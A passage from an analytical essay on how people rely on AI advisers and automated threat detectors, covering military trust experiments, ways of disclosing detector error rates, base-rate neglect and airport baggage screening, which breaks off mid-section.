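| Adviser was a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The paper links this to West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", in which a person's expectations of an AI match its real accuracy. In the experiment, however, both advisers were right half the time, so calibrated trust would have been 50%. By that standard, the public were right to largely ignore the description,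 and the cadets gave it too much weight.

The cadets' response was reasonable, since they had no way of knowing that the description was uninformative. A well-tested system usually deserves more trust than an unfinished one, and it would be sensible for people who had learned this elsewhere to apply it in the laboratory. Their behaviour shows that they noticed a plausible sign of quality. To show that their trust was calibrated, the researchers would have had to ask the cadets how often they expected each adviser to be right, and to use advisers whose accuracy actually differed.

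The public's indifference to the description may have been just as sensible. In practice the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Suppose that everyone expected an extensively tested AI to be right 90% of the time and one still in testing to be right 70% of the time. The formula for disagreements from the drone simulation then gives:

| Person's own accuracy | Chance that a tested AI is right when it disagrees | Chance that an AI in testing is right when it disagrees |
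|---|---|---|
| 77% | 73% | 41% |
| 52% | 89% | 68% |

Someone as accurate as the average cadet should switch to the tested AI's answer but ignore the AI still in testing. Someone as accurate as the average member of the public should switch for either, because even an AI still in testing would probably do better than guessing. Two people can therefore trust the descriptions equally but respond to them differently. Horowitz and Kahn found a similar pattern in the full nine-country sample, where military training can't explain it. People with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for one in testing, while people with low scores switched at much the same rate for both.

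Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy when they compared how often the groups followed wrong advice, and the cadets' advantage remained. But practice accuracy was based on only five trials, too few to measure skill well. If every member of the public had exactly the same skill, luck alone would give their practice scores a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the actual figure was 0.25. Most of the variation in the scores was noise, so adjusting for the scores removes little of the real difference in skill between the groups.

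The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, since identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that newer AI tools account for some of the cadets' higher scores for knowledge and experience of AI. The cadets all attended one American academy and earned a little course credit for taking part, while the public came from nine countries.

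Cadets also had a lower opinion of AI's accuracy than the public did. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans (net −7%), while more of the public agreed than disagreed (net +27%). Yet cadets scored slightly higher on the overall index of trust in AI, which also covers excitement about AI and views on its ethics. Anyone using a general trust questionnaire to predict which group would rely on the AI more would therefore have been wrong.

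Any of these differences could have contributed, and the experiment did not assign anyone to receive military or AI training. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training was the cause. The Defense One headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the evidence. In that article, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

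The nine-country experiment also leaves unclear how much reliance is appropriate. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI switched to its answer 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They describe this as aversion, then over-reliance, then appropriate reliance. But the rate they call appropriate is lower than the one they call averse, and a switching rate can't be judged too high or too low without knowing the AI's accuracy. Better evidence comes from people who did badly in the practice rounds. Those with more background in AI made better use of its advice, and the share of relevant decisions they got right rose with background from about 50% to nearly 70%.

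### What a description of testing can tell an operator

"Extensively tested" describes how much a system was tested but not how well it performed. A detector can still miss a third of threats after years of testing, while one that is still in testing may already catch nearly all of them. The description is useful only to the extent that the amount of testing predicts accuracy among the systems an operator is likely to encounter.

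This suggests that an operator's trust in "extensively tested" systems can be called calibrated if the advice from all systems with that description, taken together, is right as often as the operator expects. Checking this would require recording the accuracy of many such systems. Even then, the operator would be badly informed about any single system, since a group that averages 85% accuracy could include some systems at 95% and others at 60%.

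The operator also can't learn from a single phrase that a verdict of "enemy" deserves less trust than one of "friendly" when enemies are rare. The testers would have measured the hit and false-alarm rates, and could have given the operator both.

Even careful readers can misunderstand a description of an adviser's testing. Defense One said the cadets responded to "the tool's own confidence indicators". A confidence indicator is a score for each case, so it can warn an operator about a particular aircraft. The description in the experiment was about the adviser's past testing and did not depend on how clearly the aircraft could be seen.

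### Aversion among Israeli military personnel

In August 2026, *AI for Military Support*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, drew attention to an experiment in which soldiers appeared to trust AI too little. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

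In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

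The result contradicts the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends because an AI recommended it. But a preference for human sources doesn't show that participants relied too little on the AI. If the human officers were more accurate, participants were right to approve more of their recommendations. Participants could also have approved too many of the strikes each source recommended. Neither approval rates alone nor the effect of extra detail can show whether they relied on the AI appropriately. Closing the gap improves decisions if the detail helps people recognise bad recommendations, but it may do harm if the detail only makes every recommendation more persuasive.

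### Why reliance differed between the experiments

The military experiments appear to differ on whether people trust AI too much, partly because they use different measures. In the drone simulation, Holbrook and colleagues reported how often people switched their answer when the robot disagreed with them. Kahn and colleagues reported switches as a share of all advised trials, including those where the adviser agreed. Because the advice was right at random, it disagreed with the first answer about half the time, however skilled the participant was. If people switched only after disagreement, doubling Kahn and colleagues' switching rates makes them comparable with those from the drone simulation.

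The paper gives overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the text, but 14% and 23% in the tables, without explaining the difference.

| Experiment | How often people gave in when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|
| Drone simulation, students | 58% |
| Drone simulation, online participants | 67% |
| Aircraft, public | about 23% or 46% |
| Aircraft, cadets | about 13% or 28% |

The higher figures put the public's behaviour fairly close to that of the drone participants. Cadets gave in much less often on either set of figures.

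People's opinion of their own ability probably explains some of this. Participants in the drone simulation rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, whereas cadets had just learned from practice that they could identify most of the aircraft. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice trial right switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

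Confidence can also lead to real under-reliance. Collins reports in *Algorithm aversion* that 2019 research by Logg, Minson and Moore found people were less keen on an algorithm's estimate when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's. Experienced forecasters took less notice of the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Self-confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the public did worse in aircraft practice (52%) than the drone participants did on their first judgments (65% to 72%), yet switched their answers less often. People's expectations of the machine also matter. They may assume that a computer can remember eight pictures perfectly but will struggle, as they do, with an aircraft whose tail is partly hidden. On the easier aircraft trials, the public could also judge the visible features for themselves, whereas the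 drone participants had to rely on memory. Making the aircraft harder to identify raised the switching rate in the nine-country experiment by about 3 percentage points, a small effect in the expected direction.

Higher stakes could produce the Israeli result without anyone's trust in the AI changing. Suppose that destroying a real target is worth V, and that a strike would harm bystanders by an amount D whether or not the target is real. Leaving aside the harm to a wrongly identified person, a mistaken strike costs D, and failing to strike a real target costs V − D. The threshold rule then becomes

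p > D / V

Suppose an officer expects human analysts to be right 95% of the time and the AI 85% of the time. If D is half of V, the threshold is 50% and the officer should approve strikes recommended by either. If D is 90% of V, the officer should approve only those recommended by the analysts. The officer would then seem averse to the AI only when collateral damage was high, despite trusting it equally in both cases. The drone simulation had no such cautious option.

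High stakes do not always make military personnel resist a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, and then decided how to divide millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, even if that meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30, 28 changed it again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. The question has no agreed right answer, so these changes can't be counted as over-reliance, but the cadets were no more wary of the robot than of the human.

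## Telling operators the detector's error rates

A detector's manufacturer could tell operators the error rates measured in testing instead of calling the detector "extensively tested". Whether that helps depends on which figures operators receive, because the same detector can look very different when described by its hit rate, its predictive values or its overall accuracy.

### One detector described in three ways

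Du and colleagues compared these descriptions in an experiment with 60 university students. They did much the same joystick and drone-photograph tasks as the people in Chung and Yang's study, again with only one display visible at a time. Each ten-second trial offered up to 10 points for the joystick task and up to 5 for detection. In the detection task, students earned 5 points for correctly making no report when there was no threat. Correctly reporting a threat earned 5 points minus half a point for each second taken, and a wrong decision earned nothing.

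Each student did 50 trials with a poor detector and 50 with a good one. Both detectors called out "Danger" to signal a threat and otherwise stayed silent. The researchers did not tell the students that the base rate of threats was 30%.

| | Poor detector | Good detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and misses | 13 and 2 | 14 and 1 |
| False alarms and correct rejections | 11 and 24 | 4 and 31 |
| Overall success rate | 74% | 90% |
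| Positive predictive value | 54% | 78% |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | 87% | 93% |
| Correct-rejection rate (100% minus the false-alarm rate) | 69% | 89% |

One group of 20 students saw the overall success rate, another saw the two predictive values, and a third saw the hit and correct-rejection rates. The figures stayed on the screen throughout. Before starting, the students practised calculating the type of figure their group would see from an example until they got it right. After every trial, they learned whether their decision about the threat had been correct.

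| | Overall success rate | Predictive values | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detector: trust (0 to 100) | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Poor detector: followed alarms without checking | 32% | 18% | 33% |
| Poor detector: followed silence without checking | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Poor detector: correct decisions about threats | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| Poor detector: average score out of 15 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
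| Good detector: trust (0 to 100) | 77 | 72 | 70 |
| Good detector: followed alarms without checking | 58% | 48% | 55% |
| Good detector: followed silence without checking | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Good detector: correct decisions about threats | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Good detector: average score out of 15 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

The type of information students received about the detector had no significant effect on their trust, their response to alarms or the accuracy of their decisions about threats. It mainly changed how often they checked when the detector was silent. Students who knew the predictive values checked far fewer silent trials. Those who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates checked the most, which lowered their joystick scores and left them with the lowest total scores. Students who knew the overall success rate had about the same total scores as those who knew the predictive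 values.

Du and colleagues treat the negative predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so an operator whose detector is right in 92% of its silences should follow 92% of them. But the operator can't tell which silences hide a threat, and without other information should either follow them all or check them all. Checking one of the poor detector's silences would have gained at most 0.4 points on average (8% of 5) and taken attention away from a task worth up to 10. Following every silence was probably best, and most of the students who were given predictive values came close to doing so. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reanalysed the data and found that 14 of these 20 students consistently followed the poor detector's silence in the second half of the trials. In the group given the overall success rate, only 2 did so, and in the group given the hit and correct-rejection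 rates, only 5 did.

### Why the hit and correct-rejection rates helped least

An operator can apply a predictive value directly to an alarm or a silence, but must first combine hit and correct-rejection rates with a base rate to learn how often each is right. A student who skipped this step might have taken the poor detector's hit rate of 87% as the chance that an alarm was right, and its correct-rejection rate of 69% as the chance that a silence was right. The true figures were 54% and 92%, so the student would have trusted alarms too much and silences too little.

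The students' response to silence fits this mistake. Here are the six averages in order of the percentage that a student might have applied to silence:

| Percentage shown | What it measured | Followed silence without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | Poor detector's correct-rejection rate | 38% |
| 74% | Poor detector's overall success rate | 47% |
| 89% | Good detector's correct-rejection rate | 60% |
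| 90% | Good detector's overall success rate | 80% |
| 92% | Poor detector's negative predictive value | 84% |
| 97% | Good detector's negative predictive value | 91% |

People followed the detector's silence more often when they saw a higher percentage, whatever the percentage measured. Students who saw 92% for the poor detector followed its silence slightly more often than other students followed the good detector's, although the good detector's silence was more reliable. Each group had 20 people, so some of this ordering may be due to chance.

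The students could have worked out the right answer. Feedback would have shown them that about 30% of trials contained a threat, which gives the poor detector a positive predictive value of 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.22), or 54%. But few people would think to do this calculation while steering. Du and colleagues also cite a 2004 experiment in which Bagheri and Jamieson told people that a machine's hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". These people did not evidently do better than those in an earlier study who had not been given the information.

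### Whether any disclosure is better than none

Every group in Du and colleagues' experiment received some information, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without any. Schuler compared 78 students on the same task, using a detector that was right 67% of the time when it raised an alarm and 75% of the time when it didn't. One group saw these predictive values as percentages and another as frequencies. Schuler took the results for a group without information from another experiment in the same dissertation.

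The three groups' total scores did not differ significantly. In the last quarter of the 100 trials, they averaged 276 points without information, 280 with percentages and 284 with frequencies, out of a possible 375. Schuler concludes that the informed groups adjusted slightly faster. For example, when the detector was silent in the first quarter, people who saw frequencies accepted its silence without checking 48% of the time, compared with 28% for people without information. In the last quarter, the figures were 54% and 42%. Everyone received feedback after each trial, so the uninformed group could learn from experience what the others had read. This information should matter more to operators who never get such feedback.

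Earlier experiments on combat identification gave more encouraging results. Soldiers can carry a rifle-mounted device that signals transponders on the helmets of their own side. Du and colleagues describe a version that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested in 2009, in which a "friendly" reading was always right but an "unknown" reading could mean a hostile, neutral or friendly soldier. Half of the participants were told the positive predictive value, which improved their trust and reliance.

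In a 2011 follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested different ways of displaying this information. They showed it as either a pie chart or a random mesh, and either integrated it with the identification display or kept it separate. People relied on the device more appropriately, and distinguished targets better, with the mesh and with the integrated display. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence project, describes a similar result. A graphic that degraded as reliability fell helped people tell targets apart, and integrating the display led to more appropriate reliance. But Bryant adds that users do not necessarily have well-calibrated trust in such systems.

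### A mine detector with two settings

A study of mine detection tested disclosure without feedback. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 people from a Canadian university look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained a mine that the researchers had inserted. A detector drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine, and everyone worked through 100 images with it at each of two settings:

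| | Fewer alarms | More alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 78% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 12% | 24% |
| Overall success rate | 83% | 83% |
| Positive predictive value | 87% | 79% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 88% |

The researchers told one group the false-alarm rate before each set of images and did not tell the other. The informed group trusted the detector more, but neither group's trust differed significantly between the detector's two settings. That makes sense for trust in the detector as a whole, since its overall accuracy was the same at both settings. But a single trust rating can't show whether people trusted an alarm less, and the absence of an alarm more, at the setting with more false alarms, as they should have.

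When the detector raised more alarms, the uninformed group also became more willing to report a mine. Their response bias, which falls as people become more willing to say "mine", dropped from 1.12 to 1.01, while the informed group's dropped only from 1.12 to 1.09. Knocton and colleagues consider the uninformed group's shift undesirable because mines had not become more common. Meyer and Kuchar's model supports this view. In the model, someone who was as good at the task as the detector, made independent errors and gave its output the ideal weight would shift by only about 0.05, because each alarm would count for less when the detector raised more of them.

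The information did not make anyone significantly better at telling mines from other objects. After some practice, participants classified 84% of images correctly on their own, compared with 81% and 82% with the detector's help, so the detector gave them no advantage, whether or not they had the information.

The instructions were also inaccurate. They said the detector would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but these were the shares of images without a mine. As a share of all images, the figures were 12% and 6%. The script printed in the paper also seems to pair the higher false-alarm rate with "fewer" mines detected, when the reverse was true, though this may be a printing error. The informed group's extra trust may therefore have come from receiving an explanation rather than from knowing how the detector performed. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies disclose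 the positive predictive value instead.

### Stated error rates in deepfake detection

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 400 people online for *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* and analysed the answers of 390. Each person judged whether 32 pictures of faces were real or synthetic with the help of one supposed AI, then did the same with another. The researchers said that one AI had a false-positive (false-alarm) rate of 3% and the other 30%. They had actually written the labels themselves, and half of each supposed AI's labels were wrong.

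The stated rates barely affected trust, which averaged 3.75 out of 7 for the 3% system and 3.62 for the 30% system. Their effect on behaviour depended on the label and on whether people had first read about harm from deepfakes:

| | Followed the "3%" system | Followed the "30%" system |
|---|---|---|
| No reading, label "synthetic" | 59% | 53% |
| No reading, label "real" | 67% | 74% |
| Read about harm, label "synthetic" | 57% | 63% |
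| Read about harm, label "real" | 70% | 72% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who perceive a high risk prefer a system that flags too much, but this explanation is doubtful because those who had read about harm did not rate the risk any higher than the others. Across both groups, people followed "synthetic" labels about 58% of the time under either description.

People who had not read about harm trusted a "real" label more when it came from the system with more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues think these participants may have inferred that such a system misses fewer fakes. More false alarms did mean fewer misses for the mine detector, but this need not hold between two different systems. If both systems catch 80% of fakes and half of all images are fake, a "real" label is right 83% of the time with a 3% false-alarm rate and 78% of the time with a 30% rate. The participants weren't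 told the hit rates, so they couldn't know which system's "real" labels to trust more.

The instructions also explained the stated rates incorrectly, illustrating a false-positive rate of 30% as 30 real images in every 100 identified as fake. This is the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher than the false-alarm rate (at the 1% airport, 84% against 5%). Participants had in effect read positive predictive values of 70% and 97% under the wrong name, so the experiment can't show how people use a correctly explained false-alarm rate.

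### Base-rate neglect

In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky described base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore or underweight how common something is. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter predicting whether a candidate will stay in a management job for three years. The recruiter studies the candidate's CV but forgets to ask how many managers in that field stay that long. If few do, even a candidate with an excellent CV may be more likely to leave early than to stay.

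They describe two ways of making the mistake. A person may treat the possibilities as equally likely, or may read a hit rate as if it were a predictive value. For Du and colleagues' poor detector, the two mistakes give different answers:

| | Alarm is right | Silence is right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 54% | 92% |
| Treating threats and harmless cases as equally common | 73% | 84% |
| Reading the hit and correct-rejection rates as predictive values | 87% | 69% |

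Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that over-reliance on AI is often a form of base-rate neglect, in which users take the AI's suggestion as the answer instead of as one piece of evidence to combine with what they already knew. This approach can be used to judge a person's reasoning even when nobody learns whether the result was right.

When threats are rare, base-rate neglect explains why people trust alarms too much, but it also predicts that they will trust the detector's silence too little, as the table shows. It can't explain the results of the drone-strike simulation, where enemies and civilians were equally common, so ignoring the base rate would have done no harm. The participants' mistake was to overestimate the robot's accuracy.

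To reduce over-reliance, Mikhaylova and colleagues designed an interface that asks the user for an answer and the probability that it is correct before showing the AI's suggestion. It then displays the AI's hit rate and false-alarm rate, calculates the combined probability, and provides a slider that shows how the result depends on the user's initial estimate. They ask for the probability of the outcome rather than for confidence because people often judge how good their evidence is instead of how likely the outcome is.

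They have not yet tested the interface with users, and its simple form of Bayes' rule can count the same evidence twice, because the user makes the initial estimate after looking at the case and the AI may have examined the same picture. An estimate based only on how common threats are would avoid this, but would leave out anything the user noticed and the AI missed.

Other attempts to correct people's trust have not always worked. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make their use of automated advice more accurate.

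### When threats become ten times rarer

Predictive values worked well for Du and colleagues' students partly because the base rate stayed at 30%. Suppose that the drones move to an area where only 3% of trials contain a threat, and that the detectors work exactly as before:

| | Poor detector, 30% threats | Poor detector, 3% threats | Good detector, 30% threats | Good detector, 3% threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
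| Hit rate | 87% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 31% | 31% | 11% | 11% |
| Overall success rate | 74% | 69% | 90% | 89% |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 8% | 78% | 20% |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 99.4% | 97% | 99.8% |

An operator who still had the old figures on the screen would think that more than half of the poor detector's alarms were real, when only one in thirteen was. The operator could hardly notice the change from the overall success rate, which for the good detector would fall by only one percentage point even though four in five of its alarms would now be false.

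The combat-identification device has the same problem. Suppose transponders fail on 20% of friendly soldiers and everybody in the area is either friendly or hostile. If half of them are friendly, a person the device labels "unknown" is hostile 83% of the time. If 95% are friendly, the figure drops to 21%. A soldier who learned the 83% figure in training would dangerously overestimate the chance that an "unknown" person in the mostly friendly area is hostile.

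The hit rate and the false-alarm rate carry over when only the base rate changes, but other changes can affect them:

| | Threats become rarer | Staff set the detector to raise more alarms | Harmless cases look more like threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |
| False-alarm rate | Stays the same | Rises | Rises |
| Positive predictive value | Falls | Usually falls | Falls |
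| Negative predictive value | Rises | Usually rises | Falls |

Predictive values are therefore the easiest figures to use but also the most likely to be wrong at a new site. A manufacturer can supply the hit and false-alarm rates, along with the alarm setting and the kinds of cases used in the test. Someone at the site then has to supply a base rate and use it to convert these rates into predictive values. If the predictive values are displayed with the base rate used to calculate them, operators or their managers can correct them when threats become rarer or more common.

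### What a usable disclosure would contain

Most sites don't know their base rate, so a single pair of predictive values would look more certain than it is. It would be more honest to show what the detector's output means at several plausible base rates, with alarms and silences kept separate. For the poor detector, such a disclosure could look like this:

| Threats per 1,000 cases | Alarms | Alarms that are real | Threats missed |
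|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 316 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 30 | 331 | 26 | 4 |
| 300 | 480 | 260 | 40 |

Counts also save the operator from working out what each percentage is a percentage of, which the instructions in both the mine study and the deepfake study got wrong. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with counts than with probabilities, but counts did not significantly improve total scores in Schuler's experiment.

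An operator could easily recognise the site with 300 threats per 1,000 cases by its number of alarms, but would need to check some alarms to tell the other two sites apart. Among 100 alarms, the operator should find about one real threat at the site with 3 threats per 1,000 and about eight at the site with 30.

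## Screening bags and people for weapons

Bombs in cabin baggage are far too rare for checking alarms to reveal their base rate. At an airport checkpoint, a screener inspects an X-ray image of each bag for guns, knives and bombs. At many airports, an explosives detection system also analyses the image and draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that modern systems catch 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of harmless bags.

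Suppose that one cabin bag in a billion holds a bomb, that a screener inspects 200,000 bags a year, and that the detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. The screener would get about 12,000 false alarms a year and inspect a bag with a bomb about once in 5,000 years. Each alarm would have a one-in-67-million chance of being real. The screener would learn the false-alarm rate from experience within weeks, but would learn nothing about the hit rate that way.

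### How rarity affects the screener

People also become worse at finding threats themselves when threats are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that in the original experiment on this prevalence effect, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The task was an artificial version of baggage screening, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained transport security officers show the effect too.

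*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to answer "present", but their sensitivity (their ability to tell whether a target was there) did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may overstate the shift.

Whether this reluctance is a mistake depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. At the miss rates above, screeners would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images if half of the images contained one, but only three if 1% did. A screener who just wants to make few errors should demand more evidence when targets are rare. But a screener who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should be as ready to flag a suspicious image at 1% prevalence as someone who considers the two errors equally bad would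 be at 50%.

A change of cutoff may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that their attention drifts.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "absent" in studies that told them after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that an image was harmless, which strengthens the expectation that the next one will be too.

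### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system tells screeners afterwards that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports use it to keep screeners alert, give them feedback and measure their performance. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate on projected threats is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Together with undercover tests, projection raises the share of images with a threat to about 2–4%.

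At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected an average of 88% of projected threats. This figure measures the screeners' performance, not the explosives detector's. Staff also search the bags that screeners flag, so the airport learns how many of those were harmless. If real threats resembled the projected ones and turned up often enough to count, the airport could combine these two sources to work out the screeners' error rates and the base rate, as shown earlier.

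Bombs turn up too rarely in screening for us to estimate how common they are. If something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Suppose an airport has screened ten million bags without finding a bomb, and its screeners catch 88% of bombs. By this rule, fewer than one bag in about 2.9 million holds a bomb, but the true figure could easily be one in a billion.

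If attackers use a new kind of bomb that screeners catch only 10% of the time, the same record shows only that fewer than one bag in about 330,000 contains such a bomb. The hit rate on projected threats can't reveal this weakness, because the system can project only threats that someone has already recorded.

Some projections are also easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% looked unrealistic in some way. For example, a threat might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. This probably inflates the measured hit rate, but not by much. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic threat, they would still have had to catch about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall.

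Differences between kinds of threat could matter much more. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure and the 88% hit rate come from different airports and tests, so both could be correct, but a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied whether practice on inserted targets helps people find other kinds of target. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, 80% of the inserted targets were one letter and 20% were the other. The students' hit rate for the frequently inserted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an experiment with eye tracking,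 people looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently inserted letter. If screeners respond in the same way, inserting mostly images of guns will make them better at finding guns but may do little to help them find an unfamiliar bomb.

### Whether projection distorts the sense of danger

Inserted targets helped even when students received no feedback on them. Becker and colleagues infer that the main benefit comes from making targets seem more common. If so, projection works because it distorts the screener's sense of the base rate. A screener may correctly expect a threat in 3% of images, although far fewer than 3% of passengers carry one.

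If projecting fake threats onto X-ray images makes screeners expect more real ones, this does little harm when they are only deciding whether to send a bag for a search, but it could do a lot of harm if the next step were to evacuate a terminal. Suppose that 3% of images contain a projected threat and 0.01% a real one, and that the screener flags 88% of both and 5% of harmless images. A flagged image then contains a threat of some kind 35% of the time. But if the system does not announce a projection after the screener flags an image, the chance of a real threat is only about 0.2%. A screener who knows these figures can readily send bags for a search without assuming that they contain a real threat. The evidence that projection changes expectations comes from students looking for letters, so its effect on professional screeners is uncertain.

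### When screeners overrule the explosives alarm

Airports can have the screener examine the framed area and decide whether an explosives alarm is right, or have staff search every bag that sets one off, by opening it or testing it for traces of explosives.

Huegli and colleagues (2022) tested the judgment of 98 professional screeners from an international airport. The screeners looked for bombs inside laptops and other electronic devices, which hide a bomb's wires and batteries. One group had no detector. The other two had a simulated detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, and saw the devices either in separate trays or inside packed bags. The screeners knew both rates and had practised with feedback.

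| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs with an alarm that screeners flagged | 58% | 46% |
| Harmless images with an alarm that screeners flagged | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found (calculated) | about 54% | about 39% |
| All bombs found if staff had searched after every alarm (calculated) | about 85% | about 80% |

The screeners did worse with the detector than the detector would have done alone. They could partly tell real alarms from false ones, but not well enough to justify overruling the detector. In this experiment, 26% of all alarms were correct, and among the alarms that screeners dismissed, about 15% were still correct with trays and 17% with bags. For the devices in bags, searching after every alarm would have raised the share of harmless images that led to a search from about 3% to about 12%. The estimates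 in the last row of the table assume that a search finds every bomb and that screeners would treat the remaining images as before.

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the detector when it gave no alarm, because they missed most of the bombs it didn't flag. The miss rate alone doesn't prove this, since people might miss well-hidden bombs just as often without a detector. Screeners' ratings of how much they trusted the detector also weren't significantly related to how they responded to an alarm or the lack of one.

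The threshold rule supports searching every bag that sets off an alarm, even at a real airport. With the rates assumed at the start of this section and a $5 search that always finds the bomb, searching such a bag is worthwhile if a missed bomb would cost more than about $330 million, and the destruction of a full airliner would easily cost more than that. Searching a bag that set off no alarm would be worthwhile only if a missed bomb cost more than about $47 billion.

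### Alarms that point to the wrong object

An explosives detector can also raise a false alarm on a bag that contains another kind of weapon. It may mark a block of cheese, for example, when there is a knife elsewhere in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) call this a miscue in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, and tested its effects on 99 professional screeners. The simulated detector caught 75% of bombs and raised 32 false alarms. These were all on bags without a weapon for one group, all on bags with a gun or a knife for a second, and half on each kind of bag for a third.

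Screeners in the groups with miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer knives. In the group with only miscues, half of the knife images had one, so if the miscues caused the whole difference, they lowered detection of those knives by about 16 points. Guns are easier to see, and miscues affected their detection less consistently. The bombs this time were not inside electronic devices. Screeners in all three groups found 90–93% of them, which was better than the detector alone.

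Miscues complicate the addition of evidence described earlier, because the alarm draws the screener's eye away from the knife and so changes the screener's own impression of the image. A buyer can't see this danger in a false-alarm rate, because a frame around cheese counts the same whether or not the bag also holds a knife. Trust ratings didn't reflect it either, averaging about 3 out of 7 in all three groups.

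Searching every bag that sets off an alarm would make miscues helpful, because someone looking for explosives would probably find any knife inside. Huegli and colleagues recommend that airports search all these bags and that screeners still inspect every image for weapons the detector has missed.

### Graded alarms in subway screening

A detector could also help screeners judge its alarms by showing its confidence level. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared three ways of presenting the same kind of advice in a simulated subway checkpoint, where 30% of images contained a gun, a knife or another forbidden item. The binary alarm displayed "Danger" or "Safe". The four-level alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The automated decision hid every "Safe" image, so people checked only the rest.

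Eighteen graduate students each examined 100 images with every type of alarm. Six worked with a system that was right 70% of the time, six with one that was right 80% of the time and six with one that was right 90% of the time, and they knew which. Zhou's settings show how likely a forbidden item was after each message. The last column recalculates this for a subway where 0.1% of bags contain one:

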